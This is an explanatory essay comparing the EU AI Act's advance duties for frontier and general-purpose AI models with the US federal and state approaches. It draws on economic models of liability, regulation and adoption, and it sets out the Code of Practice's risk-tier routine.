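# The EU AI Act and the US Approach to Frontier AI: Rules in Advance or Action When Needed

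## What the two approaches are

The European Union regulates the most capable artificial intelligence models through a binding law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and gives the makers of these models duties that apply before any harm has occurred. The US Congress has passed no equivalent. Federal bodies rely on existing laws, lawsuits, and testing that companies agree to, and they step in when a particular problem appears. Several US states have passed binding laws of their own.

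The EU takes a rules-first approach, in which one binding law sets duties in advance across sectors. The US federal government takes a regulate-when-needed approach, relying on existing law and voluntary measures until something seems to call for more. Lawyers describe the main contrast as one between *ex ante* and *ex post* regulation. *Ex ante* regulation imposes duties before harm occurs, such as a risk assessment before release. *Ex post* regulation responds to a harm or violation through lawsuits, investigations or penalties.

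### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave an early definition. It defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is trained on very broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The definition includes models whose dangers no one has yet established, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which model will be able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the definition was too imprecise to put into a statute.

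Frontier models fit badly into the usual way of regulating products. A pacemaker has one use, and the medical device regulator can test it for that use. One frontier model may be used in a chatbot, a bank's software, a hospital's records system and a criminal's hacking tool at the same time, and a fault in the model can reach every product that depends on it. Anderljung and colleagues add that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, that a developer cannot easily stop people from misusing a model after release, and that models can spread quickly beyond the developer's control.

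*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, says only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and money to keep building frontier models. This makes supervision easier in one respect, because a regulator has few companies to watch. It also means that most of the people who understand the models well work for those companies.

### What training compute measures

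A law has to specify which models it covers. Legislators have mostly started from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which people often confuse with FLOP per second, a measure of computing speed.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the Nvidia A100 chip as an example. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about 1,000 for a year, to reach the AI Act's figure of 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs never keep every chip at full speed, so the true number would be higher. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a run of that size at tens of millions of euros.

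Compute is a practical first filter. Using more of it tends to produce a more capable model, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Because compute rises with cost, a threshold also exempts small firms. But compute is only a proxy for risk. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, and improvements after the main training run can add as much ability as using five to twenty times more compute. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use a threshold to decide which models deserve a closer look, and to choose safety measures by other means.

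Jurisdictions differ in how they decide which AI models and developers to cover. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and go into many different products, and puts its strictest duties on GPAI models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The frontier laws in California and New York apply their main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. US federal agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rejects fixed numerical thresholds altogether because the frontier moves.

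According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed around fifteen models between the two compute figures, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and three above the higher figure.

### Three choices that people run together

Regulating AI involves at least three separate choices, though people tend to debate it as a single question of how much to regulate.

Approaches to regulating AI can differ in timing, scope and force. A law can act before harm or after it. One law can cover all sectors, or each field can have its own regulator, with power over products such as vehicles or medical devices whatever technology they contain. Compliance can be mandatory or voluntary.

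An approach can act before or after harm, cover one field or many, and be binding or voluntary, in any combination. American medical device law requires makers of the riskiest devices to get approval before selling them, but it covers only one field. Negligence law covers every field but applies only after someone is injured. Both are binding. A company's promise to let the government test its model before release also applies before harm, but the company can withdraw it.

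| | Timing | Scope | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly before harm, with penalties for violations | One law across sectors | Binding, with a voluntary code as one way to comply |
| US federal government | Mostly after harm, with some testing before release | Sector by sector under existing law, plus security agencies for frontier models | Existing statutes bind; frontier testing is voluntary |
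| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Mostly before harm | One law per state for frontier developers, whatever the use | Binding |

The table simplifies both approaches. The AI Act relies on sector law where it already exists, so AI inside a toy, a car or a medical device counts as high-risk partly because other EU safety rules already cover the product. The US federal government can act early and by compulsion when it wants to. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. It had not published beforehand the conditions under which it would do so. Whether the conditions for action are published in advance seems to describe the difference between Brussels and Washington better than "early" against "late".

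### How the AI Act came to cover frontier models

The AI Act began as product-safety law. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* (2025) recounts that the Commission planned no new regulation when it adopted an AI strategy in 2018. It changed course after its expert group pointed to gaps in existing law, civil society groups demanded mandatory duties, and some companies asked for legal certainty. In its April 2021 draft, the Commission wanted to protect health, safety and fundamental rights where existing law fell short. It also feared that member states would pass conflicting national rules and split the single market.

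Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 EU decision on marketing products. Under that template, a provider checks its product against legal requirements before sale (conformity assessment), and market surveillance authorities police the product afterwards. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, put heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, and required disclosure that some others were AI.

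The 2021 draft had no rules for models without a particular purpose, which did not fit this scheme. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In May 2023 two committees of the European Parliament agreed to add duties for providers of foundation models, as Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) reported. France, Germany and Italy objected that autumn. They wanted codes of conduct for the models and legislation only for their uses, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

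The dispute ended on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour negotiation. The compromise set basic duties for all GPAI models, mainly on documentation and copyright, and further duties for systemic-risk models. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls the finished law a hybrid, mostly product safety with some protection of fundamental rights. The GPAI rules were added late, but the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI models, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The high-risk rules at the centre of the 2021 draft do not yet apply, because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them.

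### How the US approach came about

No single law sets out the American approach. Agencies apply existing statutes to products that contain AI, and courts hear claims from people those products have harmed. Presidents have dealt with much of the rest by executive order. An order directs federal agencies, but it cannot create new duties for companies without authority from a statute, and the next president can revoke it.

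The most ambitious US attempt to regulate frontier AI was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration began trying to remove rules, including state laws, that it saw as obstacles to American leadership.

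This changed with Anthropic's Mythos model, which was given only a restricted release in April 2026 after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then briefly explored reviewing the most capable models before release. According to CSIS, officials considered making the process mandatory but decided against it. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, lets companies give agencies access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. The order may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing (Austin and Barsky, 2026, *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*). Congress may go further, as Senate negotiators have been working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state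 AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The two approaches reflect a disagreement about whether existing law is enough. The Commission says on its *AI Act* page that existing legislation gives some protection but cannot deal with the specific problems of AI. The Trump administration has mostly taken the opposite view, arguing that new rules would slow development and that whoever proposes them must show they are needed. Mythos shifted the administration's view on cyberattacks, but much less on other risks.

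### Two simplifications

People often summarise all this as "Europe has rules and America has none". Both halves mislead.

The EU set its duties for frontier models in advance, but they are mostly open standards, meaning legal duties in general terms whose exact meaning is decided when they are applied. "Drive with due care" is an open standard, unlike a speed limit. Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain at release. CSIS calls these duties "broadly worded" and explains that legislators wanted flexibility because the technology was so young. Much of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a 2025 document that providers may sign to show that they meet the Act.

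In the US, three states have passed binding frontier AI laws: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All three require developers to have a safety framework and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires an independent audit, which the text of the AI Act does not. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) treats the three laws as a single coherent regime that pulls American law towards the European model. That is a fair description of their method, but they are much narrower than the AI Act. They focus on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, whereas the EU's duties also cover fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. The state laws may also not last, because Congress can override them with federal law (preemption).

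### Innovation, capture and predictability

Most arguments over which system is better come down to three questions.

The first issue is whether duties imposed in advance hinder innovation by reducing investment and delaying or preventing useful products. Critics of the rules-first approach point to compliance costs and release delays. Its defenders answer that one law is cheaper to follow than 27 national ones, and that customers are more willing to buy products they trust.

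Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or its rules come to serve the industry instead of the public. Neither approach is obviously safe from it. Somebody has to write the details that a law leaves open, and the companies know most about the subject. When testing is voluntary, companies can refuse terms they dislike.

Predictability means that a developer can know beforehand what the law requires and how the authorities will respond. The AI Act sets dates, thresholds and duties years ahead, but a provider must still guess what counts as adequate mitigation. A developer dealing only with the US federal government has fewer duties to interpret, but it cannot see the classified test that determines whether its model is covered, and the government may order restrictions on the model with little warning.

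A government has to trade off clarity, durability and limits on the drafters' influence. More detailed rules would tell developers more exactly what to do, but they would go out of date sooner and give more influence to whoever drafted them.

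## The economic case for acting before harm or after it

The economic argument for relying on lawsuits after harm occurs is that a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. If a precaution costs less than the harm it would avert, taking it saves the company money, so no official needs to order it. Most economic arguments for duties in advance are reasons why the threat of a lawsuit may be too weak.

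### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, is the standard account of when the threat of liability works. It compares liability with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

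Liability lets firms choose their own precautions, which suits activities they understand better than regulators do. A regulator who knows less will demand too much of some firms and too little of others. Liability can also be cheaper to run, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful firms too. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give felling a tree in one's own yard as a case for lawsuits, since a permit system would cost far more than it saved. They prefer regulation for air pollution, because it would be very expensive for every victim to sue every polluter.

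The threat of liability weakens when victims may never sue or when the firm cannot pay full damages. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects incentives.

Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $30 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100 million, so society should want the precaution. But a firm worth $200 billion cannot lose more than $200 billion, so its expected liability is only $20 million. It saves $10 million on average by skipping the precaution. Liability alone would make the precaution worthwhile only for a firm worth at least $300 billion.

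The chance of escaping a lawsuit has a similar effect. A firm worth more than $1 trillion could pay the full damages, but if it had only a one-in-four chance of facing a successful claim, it would expect to pay $25 million and would again skip the precaution. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this "disappearing defendant" problem from the judgment-proof problem, which needs a different remedy. A court can make up for missed lawsuits by awarding more than the harm in the cases it hears, but larger awards make no difference to a firm that is already bankrupt. Insurance could fill part of the gap, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) report in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have been moving to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

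A regulator could require the $30 million precaution. It would only need to know that the chance of disaster was above 3 in 100,000, the point at which the precaution pays for itself, but even that is hard to know about an event that has never happened. If the precaution doesn't work, the regulator will have forced the firm to waste $30 million.

Shavell concluded that the usual practice of handling everyday accidents through lawsuits and serious hazards to health or the environment through direct regulation made sense. Frontier AI has features of both. Developers know their own models best, which favours liability, and they can afford to compensate one person who received dangerous advice from a chatbot. US courts already hear such claims. The case for regulation is clearest for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds the developer's worth. Other harms lie between these extremes because a developer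 could pay for them but victims may struggle to trace them to a particular model, a problem that Guerreiro and colleagues also raise. The $1 billion damage figure in the state frontier laws is in this middle range. A firm worth $200 billion can pay $1 billion, so the case for a duty in advance at that level depends on the difficulty of suing, or on deaths that money cannot compensate for.

### How exact a duty should be

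Legislators who decide to act in advance still have to choose how precisely to write the duty. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. Officials decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas firms must guess what an open standard requires when they act, and a court or regulator settles it afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more each time someone interprets or applies them.

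Suppose a rule costs 50 to write and 1 per use, and an open standard costs 10 to write and 5 per use. The rule costs 40 more at the start and saves 4 each time, so the totals are equal at 10 uses.

| Number of uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the open standard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 5,010 |

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an open standard looks right for them. Detailed rules look better for the thousands of businesses that deploy AI in hiring, lending or medical products, because asking each of them to work out what "adequate" means would waste a great deal of money. The AI Act roughly follows this pattern. It gives makers of systemic-risk models broad duties, and for high-risk systems it relies on technical standards, which are detailed specifications that a firm can follow to show compliance.

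The number of firms is only a rough guide to the number of uses, though, because a developer has to interpret its duties for every major release. Five developers with four releases a year make 20 uses, which is enough to favour the rule. But frontier models change quickly, so a rule about them may need rewriting. If officials had to write the rule three times, at a total cost of 150, the break-even point would rise from 10 uses to 35, and the open standard would be cheaper for those 20 uses. The choice between rules and standards for frontier developers therefore depends more on how quickly a rule goes out of date than on how few developers there are.

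Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out what it requires. A firm that cannot tell how a regulator will interpret "mitigate systemic risk" may do too little, or spend heavily on the wrong thing. For small, frequent harms, this problem corrects itself, because later firms learn from early decisions. With a rare catastrophe, the first authoritative interpretation could come after the event the standard was supposed to prevent.

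### Collingridge's dilemma

Officials who wait until they know what rules to write may find that the technology is no longer easy to change. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Once the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have altered how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

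*Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes officials' early ignorance to the way technologies develop. A young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only after people build it into products and use it widely. So even officials who research it thoroughly will lack some information, because that information does not exist yet.

The dilemma doesn't settle when to act, because regulators risk targeting the wrong thing if they act early and identifying the right thing too late if they wait, when businesses and habits already depend on it. The choice depends on how much people would learn by waiting and how much harm they could still undo afterwards. Economists have built formal models of both factors.

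### A model of slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back.

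A sector should switch to the new technology when the gain from doing so today exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That expected loss is the product of four numbers: the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the size of the loss if it could not. In the paper's numerical example, the first three are 20%, 5% and 50%, so the initial risk of a disaster in a sector that cannot switch back is 0.5% a year. Each year without a disaster lowers the 20% probability, which falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40 under the paper's updating formula. Sectors should therefore adopt one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows at 2.6%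 a year.

When the technology grows at 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because its damage grows along with its abilities. In a sector where yearly damage would be three times output, the model puts the cost of being locked into the technology from the start at about 190 years of current output at the lower growth rate and about 1,050 at the higher one. The second figure is so much larger because the model discounts future damage at 4%, which barely offsets growth of 3.8%. The finding that faster growth calls for slower adoption is informative, but the specific dates mean little.

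Private firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they count only the part of the damage they would bear. The ideal remedy is a tax set separately for each sector. If officials cannot set such taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily barring the technology from only the sectors with the most potential for harm can still improve on no regulation. They see this result as a foundation for the AI Act's original approach, which put its heaviest duties on sensitive uses. The result supports the Act's frontier-model duties less directly, since those apply regardless of use.

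Much of the argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that damage would be large compared with the technology's output. When damage is small, faster growth calls for faster adoption, although gradual adoption remains best. The second is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early use might teach people how to use it safely, and that preventing misuse directly could justify faster adoption. Guerreiro and colleagues note that if people learn about harms mainly by using AI, faster release can be the better policy as long as it is reversible.

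### A model of testing and approval

Guerreiro and colleagues start from the fact that developers and regulators disagree about the danger. Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its product to everyone or beta test it with a limited group of users. A wider release is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is, but it also exposes more people to the harm. In the second period, the developer decides whether to release the product widely or withdraw it.

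If everyone agreed about the risk and the developer could pay in full, a charge equal to the harm done would be enough, much as in Shavell's account. Such a charge fails when the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society. In the earlier example, a developer that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 would expect to pay only $10 million, even if it could afford the full $1 trillion, so it would honestly believe the $30 million precaution was a waste of money. Charging for expected harm in advance doesn't solve this, because the right charge depends on the developer's private beliefs, and a developer can lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it is.

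They conclude that the regulator should control quantities directly. When the expected harm is low, it should allow full release. Otherwise, it should cap the number of test users, then approve or withdraw the product based on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the policy works even when the developer cannot pay for large harms. If a release is irreversible, such testing serves no purpose, and the regulator should allow only products whose expected benefits already exceed their expected harms.

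Developers sometimes limit releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Mythos, as an example of the testing they describe. In their model, a developer runs such tests when it is exposed to enough of the harm itself, but it will usually test on too many people and withdraw too rarely.

They consider Europe's bans and supervised testing schemes close to their optimal policy, and the US reliance on lawsuits suited to a world where developers know more than officials. For frontier models, the EU is further from that policy than the comparison suggests. The AI Act makes the provider evaluate its own model, and neither the EU nor the US has a standing legal requirement that a regulator approve the release.

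The case for approval also depends on a very capable regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by society's beliefs, so a regulator who shares those beliefs is right by definition, but an overcautious one would block useful products. Their conclusion has also changed. In the first version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that mandatory testing or regulatory approval was not enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap.

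### Precaution and permissionless innovation

These models give some structure to an argument that people often make in slogans. A supporter of precaution can argue that some harms from advanced AI would be permanent or larger than any company could pay for, and that the companies taking the risk would collect most of the profit and bear little of the loss. The supporter can add that delay only postpones the benefits, so a society that is unsure should insist on evidence of safety first.

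The claim about permanence holds for only some harms. A company can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, and the US export control directive of June 2026 showed that a government can restrict access by order. But nobody can recall a model whose files are already on thousands of private machines, and withdrawing a model does not undo what people did with it. The claim about unequal losses is strong for catastrophes, as Shavell's analysis shows, but weaker for ordinary product faults, where customers leave and courts award damages.

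The weakest claim is that delay sacrifices little. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a short delay loses little because the benefits keep growing for a very long time and because the model adds everyone's output together. But someone who dies before a treatment arrives gets nothing from the later growth. The model also has only one economy, so it cannot show what happens when one country waits and another doesn't. A precautionary policy needs a way to decide when the evidence is good enough, or the delay could continue indefinitely.

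Permissionless innovation is the opposite default, under which anyone may try a new technology without asking, and whoever wants to restrict it must show that it does serious harm. Its supporters point out that officials cannot predict the effects of a young technology, which is half of Collingridge's dilemma, and that people find uses and faults by trial and error that no committee would have thought of. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made a version of this argument about AI risk itself, saying that the way to deal with it is to "ship product and learn". Supporters also argue that courts and targeted laws can deal with actual harms once they occur, while laws written too early do lasting damage.

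The evidence for that last claim is historical. *Radical Optionality* cites the example of nuclear power, where heavy regulation arguably deprived the world of a great deal of cheap, clean energy. *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article in favour of faster growth, adds the example of the US environmental review law that took effect in 1970. The article argues that the law's faults were plain almost from the start, yet governments made little effort to improve it for decades.

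Both are good examples of laws that persist, but advocates chose them because they went badly. A list of products that governments restricted too late, such as asbestos and leaded petrol, would support acting before harm. The EU has also shown that it can change an AI law fairly quickly, by postponing the high-risk rules within about two years of the Act's entry into force. Dependence on a technology can be as hard to reverse as a law, which is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma.

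The case for acting after harm depends most on the belief that officials can repair it. That belief holds only when the harm is small enough to repair and someone can identify who caused it. "Ship product and learn" is sensible under those conditions. It is much less sensible when a release might cause a catastrophe, although a limited release can often provide the information with less risk. Neither acting before harm nor acting after it seems right in every case, and the same model can cause both repairable and catastrophic harms.

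### Using both tools

Economists long treated liability and regulation as alternatives and recommended whichever cost less to run, while governments used both. American drug makers, for example, must test a new medicine before they can sell it, and patients can still sue afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, offered a justification for combining them. Regulators lack information about each firm's risks, and firms can escape paying for the harm they cause, so each tool partly makes up for the other's weakness. A minimum standard constrains firms that the threat of a lawsuit barely affects, and liability pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed that minimum.

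Kolstad and colleagues found that negligence law can lead firms to take too little care even when every victim sues and every firm can pay. A firm pays for an accident only if a court finds that it took too little care, and the firm often cannot tell in advance how much care the court will demand. Suppose a firm is taking the ideal amount of care, and one more unit would cost $2 million and reduce expected accident costs, now $100 million, by $2 million. The firm thinks it has an even chance of losing in court, so it counts only half the reduction, or $1 million. Extra care also improves its chances in court, but if the legal standard is very uncertain, one more unit might lower the chance of losing by only half a percentage point, which is worth $0.5 million. The total gain of $1.5 million is less than the $2 million cost, so the firm cuts back to below the ideal amount.

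When the firm knows the standard fairly well, the same unit of care might lower its chance of losing in court by five percentage points, which is worth $5 million, so it takes too much care. Uncertainty can therefore lead a firm to take too much or too little care, and a minimum standard helps only if the firm would otherwise take too little. Kolstad and colleagues cite genetic engineering, then a new technology, as a field where firms could not tell what courts would expect, and frontier AI looks similar.

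Their most surprising result is that regulators should set the minimum standard of care below the ideal level when firms also face the threat of lawsuits, because the two together push firms up to the ideal. The published version, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), keeps this conclusion, and Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed the argument by adding one mild assumption. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar recommendation for harms such as death, where payment cannot fully compensate the victim. If a lawsuit has no realistic chance of success, however, the minimum should equal the ideal level, because it alone must bring firms up to that level. Kolstad and colleagues thought this might apply to new harms that nobody yet understood but that people suspected could be catastrophic.

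Combining regulation with liability works only if complying with the regulation does not end the firm's liability. Kolstad and colleagues observed that no American court of their day accepted compliance as a complete defence against negligence. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that in some situations courts should. When an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the firm, fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work, and a safety standard that reduces that fear can encourage it. Such a defence would give AI developers much more certainty. But a developer that could not be sued once it met the minimum standard would have no financial reason to do more, so regulators would have to set the minimum much closer to the ideal, which would require much more knowledge.

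## How the EU regulates frontier models

Economists recommend combining rules set in advance with liability for harm. The AI Act sets minimum duties in advance, with fines for breaking them, but leaves compensation for victims to other laws. Some members of the European Parliament want to add liability provisions, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). For now, the Act's effect on frontier models depends on what developers must do around a release and whether the European Commission can check that they have done it.

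### Rules for uses and rules for models

The Act's best-known rules, those for high-risk systems, govern what people do with AI. The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan. Anyone who sells a system for one of these uses has to meet the requirements, even if the model inside is small and old. The rules do not apply to a frontier model that people use only to draft emails.

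Suppose a software firm builds a tool for sorting job applications on top of an OpenAI model. The firm has the high-risk duties for the tool. OpenAI has separate duties for the model, which are the same whether or not anyone uses it for hiring. The model duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

National authorities oversee most AI systems, but only the Commission oversees frontier models, through its AI Office. The office also oversees systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

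### Which models the Act covers

The Act defines a GPAI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test. A model probably counts if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

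The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A common rule of thumb shows how the figures fit together:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 10^23 FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same text takes about 10^25 FLOP, the point at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

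The lower figure is only a guide. A model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather falls outside the Act even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it. A model below that figure can still be covered if it is unusually versatile. Although the guidelines do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

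Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely become providers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they do so only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, that is more than 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary customisation uses. Even then, the company generally has to document only its own changes.

The duties apply when a provider places its model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Offering the model through a paid interface, a download or an app counts. Purely internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU. The definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers disagree about how far this exclusion protects a company whose unreleased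 model causes harm during a test.

### How a model gets into the strictest category

The legal test for systemic risk is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 FLOP in training only creates a presumption that they do. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets well ahead, so the notice may be due before training finishes.

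The provider can use the notice to argue that its model is less capable than expected for its compute. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold, so a provider that stops complying while it waits for an answer risks being in breach for that period.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. A simple majority of the panel can approve an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The criteria for designation include the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset and the number of registered users. The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider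 after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

Designation lets the Commission cover a developer that reaches the frontier with less compute than the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But the threshold does not rise automatically as the frontier moves, so the presumption will cover more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology changes. Until it does, the provider of an ordinary model above the threshold has to argue that it should be exempt from the duties.

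### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 mostly sets information requirements. Every GPAI provider must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build products on it. The firm selling the job-application tool, for example, cannot assess its own product properly without knowing where the underlying model fails.

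The other two duties concern training data. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners who have reserved their rights. It must also publish a summary of what it trained the model on, using the AI Office's template. *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the template. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

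Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use, and they cannot make money from the model. They must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so a company that gives away a frontier model has the same duties as one that sells access to it.

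### Extra duties for systemic-risk models

Article 55 adds four duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools. This includes adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise from developing the model as well as from releasing or using it.
- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
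- It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against theft and misuse.

The Code of Practice fills in much of what these duties leave open.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant only for providers of systemic-risk models. Its ten commitments together describe a routine that a developer follows before and after each major release.

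The developer first writes a **framework** that sets out how it will assess and control systemic risks across its models. The framework must be in place within four weeks of the developer notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. The developer sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days and reviews the framework at least once a year.

For each model, the developer then has to examine four **risks**:

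- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer also has to look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. For every risk it identifies, it works out how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The tests have to bring out what the model can do. For example, if attackers could connect the model to hacking software, a test without that software would understate the danger.

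The developer judges the results against **risk tiers** it has defined itself. Each tier describes a measurable level of capability, and for each risk at least one tier must be above what the model can currently do. For example, a developer might say that a model reaches the first cyber tier when it helps a novice use known attack tools, and the second when it can break into a well-defended network on its own. The developer must also state which safeguards would make the risk at each tier acceptable, with a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

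The Code specifies in detail how a company should decide whether to release a model, but it lets the company choose the most important number, which is where to set its risk tiers. Two developers with equally capable models could set different tiers and reach opposite conclusions about release while both following the Code. The AI Office can challenge a tier that looks too lenient, but it has to argue that the company's judgment was inadequate, since there is no official tier to compare it with.

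The developer records the outcome in a **model report**, which describes the model, the test results, the safeguards and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. The developer can release the model before the AI Office finishes reading the report. For its most capable models, the developer must update the report at least every six months.

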